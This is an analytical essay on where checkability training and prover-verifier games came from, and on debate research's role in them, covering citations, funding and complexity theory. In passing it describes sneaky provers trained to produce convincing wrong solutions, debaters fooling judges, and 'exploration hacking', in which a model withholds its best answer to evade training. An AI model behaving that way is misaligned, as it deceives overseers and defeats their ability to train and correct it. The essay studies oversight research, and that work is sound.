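In the second paragraph of their introduction, Anil and colleagues write that complexity theory has greatly expanded the notion of proof, mostly through games between a powerful, untrusted prover and a limited, trusted verifier. "Taking inspiration from this", they propose a game in which both players learn.

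Their sources for the theory are all introductory. They cite Goldreich's *Probabilistic Proof Systems: A Primer* (2008) for the general picture, and Arora and Barak's textbook *Computational Complexity* (2009) and a 2019 YouTube lecture by Justin Thaler for interactive proofs. They don't cite either of the 1985 papers that introduced interactive proofs, or Shamir's theorem. The only Goldwasser paper they cite is the 2021 work on PAC verification, which they describe as orthogonal to their own.

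Citations of secondary sources are fairly good evidence that the authors used the theory. People often cite a famous paper without opening it, but the reference to Thaler's lecture links to a point 829 seconds into the recording, which suggests that somebody watched it and found the explanation useful.

Anil and colleagues took only the two roles and the conditions of completeness and soundness from these sources. In the terms above, the theory gave them a definition and a motivation, but no theorem.

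Anil and colleagues discuss debate near the end of the related work, in a paragraph on AI safety. They say their game differs from the 2018 proposal by Irving and colleagues in two ways. It has one debater instead of two, and they want to use it to discover proof protocols, whereas Irving and colleagues expected that having opposed debaters would be enough to make the system robust.

They then liken their approach to that of a different work on debate, the 2020 progress report by Barnes and Christiano. They say their approach captures the spirit of "the adversarial debate game from the rationalist community", which was meant to find out which forms of human argument lead most reliably to the truth. This description is slightly misleading because the report, though it appeared on LessWrong, a forum associated with that community, continued OpenAI's own work on the 2018 proposal.

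Anil and colleagues are therefore contrasting two stages of research on debate. They reject the earlier expectation that competition would be enough and side with the later search for rules that favour honest arguments. By August 2021, then, they knew the debate literature well enough to prefer one part of it, though this doesn't show that they had read it before they thought of their game.

Anil and colleagues cite debate once more, under interpretability, with a brief mention of a 2020 paper by Hildebrandt and colleagues. In that paper, two agents search a database of facts for evidence for and against a statement, and a classifier decides whether the statement is true. The citation shows that Anil and colleagues also knew of debate before a learned judge from work outside AI safety.

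### Single-turn debate or consultancy?

Kirchner and colleagues say in their abstract that the 2021 game inspired their training algorithm. In their related-work section, they discuss complexity theory and scalable oversight under separate headings, and they include debate under scalable oversight.

They first compare their setup to a single-turn debate in which both sides speak at the same time, since the helpful and sneaky provers try to convince the verifier of different answers. But the verifier never sees the two solutions side by side, so they conclude it is closer to *consultancy*. In consultancy, a judge hears from a single adviser, who argues for the right answer half the time and a wrong one otherwise.

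This connection to consultancy is awkward because debate researchers mostly use consultancy as the baseline that debate should beat. Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that human judges did better with debate, as Kirchner and colleagues report. Hammond and Adam-Day mention two further studies from 2024 that used language models. Kenton and colleagues found that debate outperformed consultancy but improved little on a judge working alone. Arnesen and colleagues found that training the provers made judges more accurate in debate but not in consultancy.

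These results don't refute checkability training. In much of the earlier work, judges answered questions about a story that only the debaters could read, while the 2024 verifier receives the whole problem and learns from known answers. The comparison also describes only a similarity, and Kirchner and colleagues don't claim to have started from debate or consultancy.

The paper also cites AI safety work other than debate. It uses Christiano and colleagues' paper on amplification and a 2018 research agenda by Leike and colleagues to explain why answers that weaker systems can check might also help people. It cites a 2022 essay by Leike on alignment taxes for the phrase "legibility tax", and Hubinger's 2020 proposal of "AI safety via market making" for a version with several turns, in which the prover argues alternately for each answer. Even without the debate citations, safety research would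 still motivate the paper.

### Who first connected these games to alignment?

Kirchner and colleagues write that the 2021 paper "first made the connection from prover-verifier games to the alignment problem". If they mean only games with that name, the claim is true but not very informative, because the 2021 paper introduced the name.

The claim to have made the connection first is wrong if it concerns the general idea, because Irving and colleagues had proposed debate for alignment three years earlier, in 2018. Hammond and Adam-Day define prover-verifier games broadly enough to include debate, and they list the 2018 proposal among the earlier instances of the idea.

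The 2021 paper also contains less about alignment than the credit suggests. Anil and colleagues open with the reliability of machine learning in high-stakes uses. They give AI safety one paragraph of related work and list safe interaction with systems people can't trust as the last of three possible applications. Kirchner and colleagues cite the 2018 proposal in their next paragraph, as one of several methods that assume judging an answer is easier than producing it. They evidently knew of the proposal, so they most likely thought of debate as a separate method.

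### Does Micali's paper fit?

Kirchner and colleagues write that their training is most similar to learning a verification protocol for NP, and cite Silvio Micali's *Computationally Sound Proofs* (2000). Anil and colleagues make the same comparison but cite Goldreich's primer, an ordinary source for it. Micali's paper is a stranger choice because the notion of NP dates from the early 1970s.

Micali instead wanted proofs that a verifier can check in much less time than it takes to read an ordinary proof in full. In return, he accepted that a prover with enough computing power could cheat. Chen and colleagues cite him and Kilian as the founders of a line of work on extremely efficient verification of NP statements. The 2024 verifier, by contrast, reads the whole solution.

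Micali's paper does fit in one respect, since its notion of soundness, like the 2024 definition, covers only a limited range of provers. Kirchner and colleagues could have cited him for that, but they don't make the connection. Without it, the citation is defensible only if "verification protocol for NP" means any method of checking NP statements.

Kirchner and colleagues also suggest that letting the verifier and prover exchange more messages should greatly increase sample efficiency "based on complexity theory", and cite Goldwasser and colleagues' paper on PAC verification. The suggestion may be right, but the cited result doesn't establish it. That paper concerns a verifier that lacks data, whereas Kirchner and colleagues point out elsewhere that their verifier lacks ability. According to Anil and colleagues, the paper also found savings even with a single round.

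Neither slip affects the experiments, but they suggest that complexity theory influenced the design of the 2024 method less than the number of citations might imply, since the authors needed the works mainly for comparison.

### Two family trees for debate

Amit and colleagues describe debate as a branch of complexity theory. They cite Condon and colleagues' 1995 paper for "debate systems", then cite Irving and colleagues' 2018 proposal and doubly-efficient debate as works that considered such systems for aligning AI models with human values. This puts the mathematics in the right order, since the 1995 theorem came first and concerns a similar contest. But Irving and colleagues never cite Condon and colleagues, and the passage isn't evidence that the 2018 proposal drew on the 1995 paper, although someone who read nothing else would conclude that it did.

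Chen and colleagues give another history, in which researchers studied debate because they wanted results that relativise. They credit Irving and colleagues with introducing the model. At the time of the 2018 proposal, however, Irving and colleagues said they had arrived at debate while trying to understand amplification. Relativising is a good reason to value debate today, and later authors could easily have read that reason back into its origin.

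In a revised version of their paper, Amit and colleagues also claim to have influenced reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. This is possible, since their preprint on self-proving models appeared in May 2024 and Lambert and colleagues described the method later that year. But rewarding a model when a program accepts its answer is a simple idea, and several groups could have had it independently. Establishing influence would require evidence from Lambert and colleagues' side.

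The same version notes that the 2024 legibility experiments used a relaxed form of completeness that matches its own definition. Kirchner and colleagues cited the preprint two months after it appeared, but only to contrast its hand-written verifier with their learned one, so this match may also be a coincidence.

### Fifteen references, none older than 2017

Kim and Lee cite no work on interactive proofs or debate, although they use the words "prover", "verifier", "completeness" and "soundness" throughout and prove a theorem about when completeness and soundness hold. The oldest of their 15 references dates from 2017, and most are about language models, datasets or training algorithms.

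They connect to the older ideas through three papers. They take the game from Anil and colleagues, and the definitions, the reward and the outline of the proof from Kirchner and colleagues. They cite a 2022 paper on scalable oversight by Bowman and colleagues for the general problem of checking models more capable than the checker. The citations in the first two papers lead directly to both complexity theory and debate.

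Kim and Lee cite the 2024 paper repeatedly, but their main text presents the separate translator as their own proposal and doesn't mention that Kirchner and colleagues had suggested one. Kim and Lee may have thought of it independently. A citation count would show a strong link between the two papers but miss the shared idea of a separate translator, which may be the most important part of that link.

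### The six papers side by side

The table lists the main works the six papers cite from each field and what each citation is for. "The 1985 paper" is the one by Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff.

| Paper | Complexity theory | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Anil and colleagues | Goldreich's primer: motivation. Arora and Barak, Thaler: definition. PAC verification: acknowledgement | Irving and colleagues: contrast. Barnes and Christiano: kinship. Hildebrandt and colleagues: acknowledgement |
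| Kirchner and colleagues | PAC verification: inspiration for the definitions, and contrast. Micali: likeness to NP. The 1985 paper and Babai: possible extension | Irving and colleagues: acknowledgement. Michael and colleagues: comparison with consultancy |
| Amit and colleagues | The 1985 paper: definition. Shamir: how far the method could reach. Condon and colleagues: origin of debate systems. PAC verification: contrast | Irving and colleagues, Brown-Cohen and colleagues: contrast |
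| Hammond and Adam-Day | The 1985 paper: motivation and definition. Shamir: theorem that gives the class of a protocol | Irving and colleagues: earlier instance of the same idea. Brown-Cohen and colleagues: acknowledgement. Kenton and colleagues, Arnesen and colleagues: contrast |
| Kim and Lee | None | None |
| Chen and colleagues | The 1985 paper and Babai: definition. Barbara and colleagues: limit to overcome. Kilian: protocol used in proofs | Irving and colleagues: motivation and contrast. Brown-Cohen and colleagues: closest model, and an example |

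The 2021 and 2024 papers that developed checkability training cite complexity theory and debate in similar numbers, but for different purposes. They take their definitions and stated inspiration from complexity theory, and cite work on debate for comparison, mostly to explain how their own method differs. None of them uses a theorem from either field to prove its main result.

Debate matters more in the paper by Chen and colleagues, which designs protocols and trains no models. We can't judge the origins of checkability training from this work, because the paper belongs to a different line of research that started from debate and returned to a single prover.

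### How machine learning papers cite

Whether a missing reference means anything depends on the field's citation habits. In *Forgotten Knowledge* (2023), Singh, Rungta and colleagues examined about 71,500 papers on natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. About 62% of the works those papers cited had appeared in the preceding five years, and only about 17% were more than ten years old. Of Kim and Lee's 15 references, ten are at most five years old and none is more than ten. Their references are therefore somewhat newer than is typical in the field, but not remarkably so for a short paper about training language models.

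Researchers disagree about why citations of older work have declined. Nguyen and Eger (2024), in *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?*, found that reference lists had become younger across all the areas of AI they studied, and attributed this to how quickly these areas produce new results. Wahle and colleagues (2025), in *Citation Amnesia*, compared 20 fields and found that citations of older work had declined most in language processing and machine learning. They argue that growth in the number of papers doesn't explain the decline. On either account, the absence of a 1985 paper from a reference list is weak evidence that its ideas had no influence.

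Language researchers also cite few works from outside computer science. *We are Who We Cite* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2023) reports that less than 3% of the citations in language-processing papers go to mathematics. That figure doesn't show how often these papers cite complexity theory, because complexity theory usually counts as computer science.

Lipton and Steinhardt's *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) criticizes, among other faults, theorems that lend authority to an experimental paper without supporting its main claims, and vague appeals to results from other fields. Part of this criticism applies to the 2024 paper. Its theorem assumes a prover that can compute any function, and its reference to complexity theory on the value of more rounds is vague. But Kirchner and colleagues state plainly that their experiments don't match the theorem's assumptions, and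 they base their claims about legibility on tests with people.

The dates in a reference list can be misleading. Kirchner and colleagues cite the 1985 paper from a 2019 collection of its authors' work, so their text gives dates 34 years apart for two papers from the same conference. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* cites the 1989 journal version for the same definition. An automated count could treat the original, the reprint and the journal version as three separate works, and would record the reprint as recent.

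### Ideas too familiar to cite

Important sources sometimes go uncited because their ideas have become common knowledge. In the 1968 edition of *Social Theory and Social Structure*, the sociologist Robert Merton called this "obliteration by incorporation". People stop citing the source and eventually forget where the idea came from. Few physicists, for example, cite Newton when they use his laws of motion. Merton also observed that people often credit an idea to the author from whom they learned it, who may only have passed it on.

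Both processes could explain the missing references to interactive proofs. Complexity theorists can use "completeness" and "soundness" without citing a source because their readers know where the terms come from. Anil and colleagues cited the textbook and lecture where they learned the terms. Kim and Lee cited the two papers on prover-verifier games where they found them. The terms stayed the same at each step, but the cited sources became more recent.

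A missing citation is hard to interpret, since it could mean that an idea had no influence or that everyone had absorbed it. The surrounding text can help show which. Kim and Lee state completeness and soundness as formal conditions, in a form that goes back through their sources to complexity theory, so the field influenced their work even though they don't cite where the form originated.

Their paper shows no such trace of debate. Its method has no second prover that answers the first, and no judge who compares opposing arguments. The sneaky role could have come from debate, but it could equally have come from the hostile prover in the definition of soundness. Obliteration is also a less plausible explanation for missing references to debate, because debate is a recent idea with a recognisable name, and researchers who discuss it usually cite the 2018 proposal.

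### The limits of this evidence

A reference list records what authors chose to mention when they finished a paper, but not the order in which they read things. They may add a work after the research is done because a colleague or reviewer pointed it out, and they may leave out a conversation that started the project. Anil and colleagues could have thought of their game after reading about debate, then looked up interactive proofs to make it precise. They could also have started from a lecture on interactive proofs, discovered debate while writing the related-work section, and ended up with the same list.

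Anil and colleagues' statement of inspiration favours the second history. They volunteered it in a prominent place, and the game's design is consistent with it. But authors also care how their work looks, and in a paper for machine learning researchers, a well-established mathematical theory is a more respectable source than a progress report on an internet forum. Still, Anil and colleagues cited that report warmly, which makes it less likely that they were hiding debate's influence.

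Early drafts, dated notes or the authors' recollections would be better evidence of the order of events. They could show only what the authors had in mind, not whether someone else would have reached the same method by another route.

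## Who contributed what, and what would have happened without debate

Debate deserves counterfactual credit for checkability training only if the method would have appeared later, in a worse form, or not at all without it. Judging this requires imagining a world without the 2018 debate proposal and the work that built on it, but with everything else unchanged, including research on interactive proofs, generative adversarial networks and amplification.

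Debate researchers could have given the developers of checkability training ideas, a motive, colleagues or money. These can also come from separate sources. A researcher may take an idea from a textbook, learn from a colleague why it matters, and draw a salary from a government. The evidence for each contribution also differs. Ideas are visible in a method's design, motives in what researchers say about its purpose, and people and money in affiliations and acknowledgements.

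### The parts and their earliest sources

Nearly all the ideas are older than the debate proposal. Adversarial testing, for example, goes back at least to 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues and Biggio and colleagues showed that small, deliberate changes to an input can make a trained network give a wrong answer. Christiano, Leike, Amodei and others had also already trained models on human judgment in 2017, using people's choices between pairs of short clips of behaviour.

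The table gives the earliest known source of each part of checkability training, and the form that part took in the 2018 proposal.

| Part | Earliest known source | Form in the 2018 debate proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted prover and weak verifier | Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, and Babai, 1985 | Two debaters and a judge |
| Completeness and soundness | The same two papers, 1985 | Absent; Brown-Cohen and colleagues stated them for debate in 2023 |
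| Opposed provers | Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer, 1981, if the two kinds of choice in alternation count as players | The central idea |
| Learned verifier | The discriminator of Goodfellow and colleagues, 2014 | A model that predicts human verdicts |
| Verifier-first order | The definition of soundness, 1985; for players that learn, Anil and colleagues, 2021 | A judge that stays fixed while the debaters learn |
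| Adversarial testing | Szegedy and colleagues, and Biggio and colleagues, 2013 | A dishonest player that searches for moves to fool a fixed judge |
| A person as the final verifier | For judging behaviour, Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017; for judging arguments, Irving and colleagues, 2018 | The purpose of the proposal |

Debate is the earliest source for only one aspect of the last part. People had already judged what models did, but Irving and colleagues proposed that a person should judge arguments from AI systems that might be trying to mislead. The 2024 experiments did not use people's verdicts in training, so debate contributed more to the method's purpose here than to its algorithm.

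However, the 2018 debate proposal contained some version of almost every part. Someone who had never heard of interactive proofs could have started from debate, dropped one debater and trained the judge on known answers. The 2018 experiment with handwritten digits resembles the later attacks on frozen verifiers, because its dishonest player tried thousands of continuations to find moves that would fool the judge. The table doesn't show which route Anil and colleagues took, only that they could have found nearly all the parts elsewhere.

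### The case that debate deserves little credit

The ideas behind the prover-verifier game existed before 2018, which is one argument for giving debate little credit. But ideas can go unused for years. Interactive proofs and adversarially trained networks were both available in 2014, and the game appeared only seven years later. If debate had been the only relevant development in those years, this delay would suggest that the game depended on it.

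Other researchers were moving towards similar designs. In May 2018, the same month as the debate proposal, Dvijotham and colleagues published *Training Verified Learners with Learned Verifiers*. They trained one network to do a task and a second to prove limits on how badly the first could violate a stated requirement. Chang and colleagues introduced their game a year later. It did not require the judge to withstand every possible prover, but researchers could have taken that condition from any textbook on interactive proofs.

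Another argument is that Anil and colleagues name complexity theory as their inspiration. Their acknowledgements are consistent with this. They worked at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, and were funded by Canadian public bodies and the institute's corporate sponsors. They thank seven people, none of whom wrote the debate proposal. One is Jacob Foerster, who co-invented a training method that Hammond and Adam-Day describe as designed to influence how an opponent will learn. The good and bad orders of play in the 2021 game also differ in whether a player anticipates its opponent's learning.

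This is fairly good evidence that the 2021 game received no funding and little direct help from debate researchers. It is weaker evidence that the game didn't draw on their ideas, because people can take an idea from a paper without meeting its authors, and Anil and colleagues had read the debate literature by the time they published.

Complexity theorists developed PAC verification and self-proving models, which partly supports the argument that they reached learned proofs by their own route. But both rely on a verifier that people write. A theorist who can prove that a verifier is sound has no reason to train one, so this route might never have led to a learned verifier. Merlin-Arthur classifiers do train both sides, but they appeared in 2022, after the prover-verifier game, so they aren't clear evidence of independent discovery.

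A more convincing alternative route starts from machine learning. In October 2021, Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI published *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They introduced the GSM problems that Kirchner and colleagues later used, and trained a language model to judge whether another model's solutions were right. To reach something like the 2024 method, someone would have had to train the solver to produce both right and wrong solutions that convinced the verifier, then retrain the verifier on the results. Adversarial training was already standard, so these steps didn't require debate, though it's uncertain whether anyone would have taken them.

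### The case that debate deserves more

The 2018 debate proposal's link to complexity theory was a textbook theorem about two-player games, so supporters of debate overstate what it did if they say it had already connected interactive proofs to alignment. Barnes and colleagues came closer to making that connection in 2020 with their result on cross-examination.

Debate contributed a way of posing the problem, in which supervising a powerful AI system is a game before a weak judge and the question is what happens if everyone plays well. In amplification, a person also supervises a stronger system, but nobody tries to win an argument before a judge. Without debate, researchers would still have worried about supervising systems more capable than themselves, but they would have had to find the adversarial version of the problem elsewhere. Interactive proofs include that version, though without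 people or learning.

The supporters' next premise, that Anil and colleagues knew this work when they wrote their 2021 paper, is true, but it doesn't show that they needed debate. They motivate their game with familiar failures of deep learning, such as vulnerability to adversarial attacks, erratic behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, and confidence in wrong predictions. These failures are reason enough to want answers that people or simpler systems can check, so the paper's introduction could have been the same without debate.

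Debate might still have influenced the design by giving the researchers something to react against. They contrast one prover with two, but they may have made that comparison only after settling on the design, or they may have considered using two provers and rejected the idea.

The supporters' best evidence is about the language-model version. In a footnote, Kirchner and colleagues credit the project to OpenAI's "Superalignment Games team". Superalignment was OpenAI's name for its effort to align AI systems much more capable than people. The word "Games" suggests an interest in training models through contests, of which debate was the best-known example in alignment research, but a team's name alone is weak evidence.

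The team had close ties to two of the three people who proposed debate, Christiano and Amodei. Jan Leike, one of the paper's authors, had worked with both on the 2017 research into human preferences, and with Christiano again on a 2021 project that trained models to summarise books. Jeff Wu, whom Kirchner and colleagues thank for technical insights, was first author on the book project.

It had equally close ties to research on trained verifiers. Leike, Harri Edwards and Yuri Burda also co-wrote *Let's Verify Step by Step*, which used human labels for individual steps to train models that solve maths problems. Leike and Nat McAleese had worked on models that critique other models' answers. Kirchner and colleagues suggest using the sneaky prover to produce flawed solutions for training such critics. A critique is much like the opening reply in a debate, so the 2018 proposal may have influenced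 this research too. But a team with this background could have thought of training a prover and a verifier together without drawing directly on debate.

### A motive with several sources

Kirchner and Yining Chen, two of the 2024 authors, explained their aims in interviews for VentureBeat's *OpenAI used a game to help AI models explain themselves better* (2024). Kirchner said that once models surpass people, it "might be very tricky at some point for humans to reliably evaluate" their answers. Chen said the method had potential for aligning models more intelligent than humans. OpenAI gave the same reason in its post of 17 July 2024, which connects the work to future superintelligent systems. The post names the 2021 game as the inspiration and does not mention debate.

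Irving and colleagues started from the same worry in 2018, but so did Christiano in his work on amplification. Later that year, Leike and others published a research agenda on using AI systems to help people evaluate other AI systems. Any of these could have motivated the 2024 team.

Counterfactual credit can overlook a contribution when another would have had the same effect. If two neighbours both report a house fire and either call would have been enough to save the house, neither neighbour gets counterfactual credit, even though the house would have burned down if neither had called. Debate, amplification and Leike's agenda may be related to legibility training in a similar way. Removing debate alone might have changed little, but removing all three could have left OpenAI without a reason to study whether small models can stand in for human judges.

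Debate helped motivate this work, but how much is hard to measure. It did more to motivate the 2024 experiments than the 2021 game, because the later work aimed mainly to make answers legible to people, whereas Anil and colleagues mentioned human users mostly as a future application.

### Grants, thanks and comments on drafts

OpenAI also paid for some of the theory that followed. It gave Hammond and Adam-Day, two researchers at Oxford, a Superalignment Fast Grant and free use of its models. They had further support from the Long-Term Future Fund, part of the charity Effective Altruism Funds, and from a British research council. Money from organisations concerned about advanced AI thus helped them turn the 2021 game into a general theory of learned interactive proofs.

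In their acknowledgements, Hammond and Adam-Day thank people from almost every group in this history: Anil and Grosse from the 2021 paper, Kirchner and McAleese from the 2024 paper, Brown-Cohen and Piliouras from research on debate, and Orr Paradise from the work on self-proving models. The 2021 acknowledgements contain no such mixture, which suggests that the groups came into contact after the prover-verifier game existed. If so, that contact can't explain the game's origin, though it may have improved later work. Hammond and Adam-Day name interactive proofs as their inspiration.

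In their 2024 paper, Kirchner and colleagues thank the complexity theorist Boaz Barak for feedback on earlier drafts. Barak co-wrote the textbook from which Anil and colleagues took their account of interactive proofs. But people usually comment on a draft when the experiments are finished or nearly finished, so his feedback is more likely to have changed how the team explained its results than which method it tried.

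This money and advice came after the 2021 game, so they could not have caused it. The grants may have helped the idea spread, but debate deserves credit for that only if OpenAI would not otherwise have funded such work. OpenAI had other reasons to fund it, since the problem of supervising superhuman systems existed whether or not anyone had proposed debate as a solution.

### Independent discovery or a head start

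Five related projects appeared between May and December 2024. Hammond and Adam-Day describe their own work as concurrent with the legibility experiments, self-proving models, and two studies of debate, one by Kenton and colleagues and one by Arnesen and colleagues. The fact that several groups published similar work at once does not by itself show that each would have succeeded without the earlier work the others built on.

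The two debate studies clearly depend on the 2018 debate proposal, while Hammond and Adam-Day started from the 2021 prover-verifier game, as did Kirchner and colleagues. Only the self-proving models came from a separate line of theory. All five projects appeared at about the same time, most likely because language models had recently become good enough to write arguments or proofs for another system to check. Debate research did not produce those models. Even if someone had invented the prover-verifier game in 2016, nobody could have used it to train a model to write readable solutions to maths problems until language models improved.

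This limits how much debate could have accelerated the language-model version. Even if Anil and colleagues got their idea from debate, and nobody would otherwise have published a similar game until 2022 or 2023, OpenAI could still have run its experiments in 2024. A delay of that length is only a guess, but related work on trained verifiers and Merlin-Arthur classifiers makes it plausible.

However, a replacement might have been worse. The most obvious way to train a prover against a learned verifier is to reward the prover with the verifier's score. Kirchner and colleagues tried this, and in their small pilot people became no better at judging the solutions. Separate helpful and sneaky roles may therefore be essential to legibility, and a team that started from ordinary reinforcement learning could have missed them. The team could also have found these roles in the definition of soundness,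 in the game of Chang and colleagues, or in consultancy. Of these three sources, only consultancy would have been unavailable without debate.

Anil and colleagues' theorem about the order of play would have been easier to miss, because a team that trained its networks by trial and error might have got good results without knowing why the verifier should commit first. Debate had no obvious influence on the theorem, since the judge in debate is fixed and the question of who should move first never arises.

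### Problems from debate in complexity theory

Debate has had a much clearer influence on complexity theory. Chen and colleagues took their problem, how to make single-prover theorems relativise, from research on debate. They acknowledge support from the Alignment Project, a fund run by the UK AI Security Institute.

The grant doesn't seem to have created their interest in the problem. They cite AISI's essay on it with an access date of 26 June 2025, the month before the fund launched. The grant may still have allowed them to pursue the problem further or faster.

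In 2008, Goldwasser, Yael Tauman Kalai and Guy Rothblum published doubly efficient proofs, which let a weak computer delegate work to a stronger one and check the result with little computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues adapted the idea to debate in 2023. The 2026 paper, which Kalai wrote with two coauthors, adapts it again.

The paper ends with a problem that comes directly from AI oversight. In existing models of delegation, the verifier has a procedure for the task but lacks the time to run it. Chen and colleagues ask whether a verifier could check a task for which it has no procedure. This is the usual situation when people train an AI system to do something they don't know how to do themselves.

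According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the Alignment Project began with over £15 million and has grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Its first round attracted more than 800 applications from 42 countries and funded 60 projects. In one of them, at the non-profit LawZero, one component of a system proposes hypotheses and another checks them, like a prover and verifier. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning.

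In *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference*, a message to users of the proof-checking software Lean, Irving (2025) wrote that a core theme of the project was to increase the number of experts in complexity theory and other areas working on AI safety, including people new to the field. Irving was also the first author of the 2018 debate proposal.

AISI's agenda for complexity theorists lists ten problems about improving debate and four about prover-verifier games. The debate problems are also more specific. One is to find a protocol that provably prevents *exploration hacking*, in which a debater withholds its best answer so that training won't reinforce it. Another is whether techniques from proofs with several provers could bring counterarguments back into prover-estimator debate. A separate part of the agenda is to define a kind of honesty weaker than correctness, so that debate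 could at least return a model's genuine best guess when nobody can establish the right answer. By comparison, one of the prover-verifier problems is whether there are good protocols for training a prover.

*The Alignment Project by UK AISI* explains that much of the variation in detail reflects what its teams and their collaborators had worked on so far, so the difference doesn't mean that AISI considers debate more important. The explanation also supports the claim of influence, because researchers who had spent years on debate were choosing which problems to put before theorists.

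Complexity theorists also had other routes into AI safety. Open Philanthropy's list of grants, *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, includes one to the University of Texas at Austin for research on AI safety and computational complexity theory, with no stated connection to debate. Funding may not last, however. According to the website for UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, applications have closed and a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, although AISI expects to offer other academic grants.

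Without debate, cryptographers might still have developed protocols like those of Chen and colleagues. They already had the main tools, and checking a computation that draws on a large database is a practical problem in its own right. But they would have had less reason to treat a person as an oracle or to ask how a verifier could use fewer human judgments. Debate therefore deserves much more credit for this theory than for the 2021 game.

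### Does debate research pay off if nobody uses debate?

Research on debate could be worthwhile even if no laboratory ever trains a model using debate, provided the results improve other methods. Legibility training is a weak example of this benefit because its central design has well-documented sources outside debate, and the motive it shares with debate had other sources too. Counting all of legibility training as a return on past spending on debate would therefore overstate that return.

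The 2026 work on single-prover protocols is a better example, because theorists took up a specific question from debate researchers and proved new theorems about it. So far, though, the results are mainly theoretical. Chen and colleagues leave experiments to future work, including testing which realistic oversight tasks are robust enough for their protocols. If few are, the theorems will have little practical value for AI safety.

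A fair accounting also includes what the same people and money could have achieved elsewhere. Debate researchers directed theorists towards debate partly because it was the topic the researchers knew best. If AISI had instead written ten detailed problems about learned verifiers, theorists might have made more progress on the guarantees that checkability training lacks. But they might also have found those problems too vague to work on, because the behaviour of trained verifiers, unlike debate, has no precise theorem at its centre.

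The failures found in debate research may also be useful for testing legibility training, whether or not anyone deploys debate. Some of the tricks that Barnes and colleagues recorded, such as shifting the meaning of a word, could work equally well in a written solution that a person judges with nobody to object. Kirchner and colleagues don't cite that work, but a larger test could include deceptive solutions that use those tricks.
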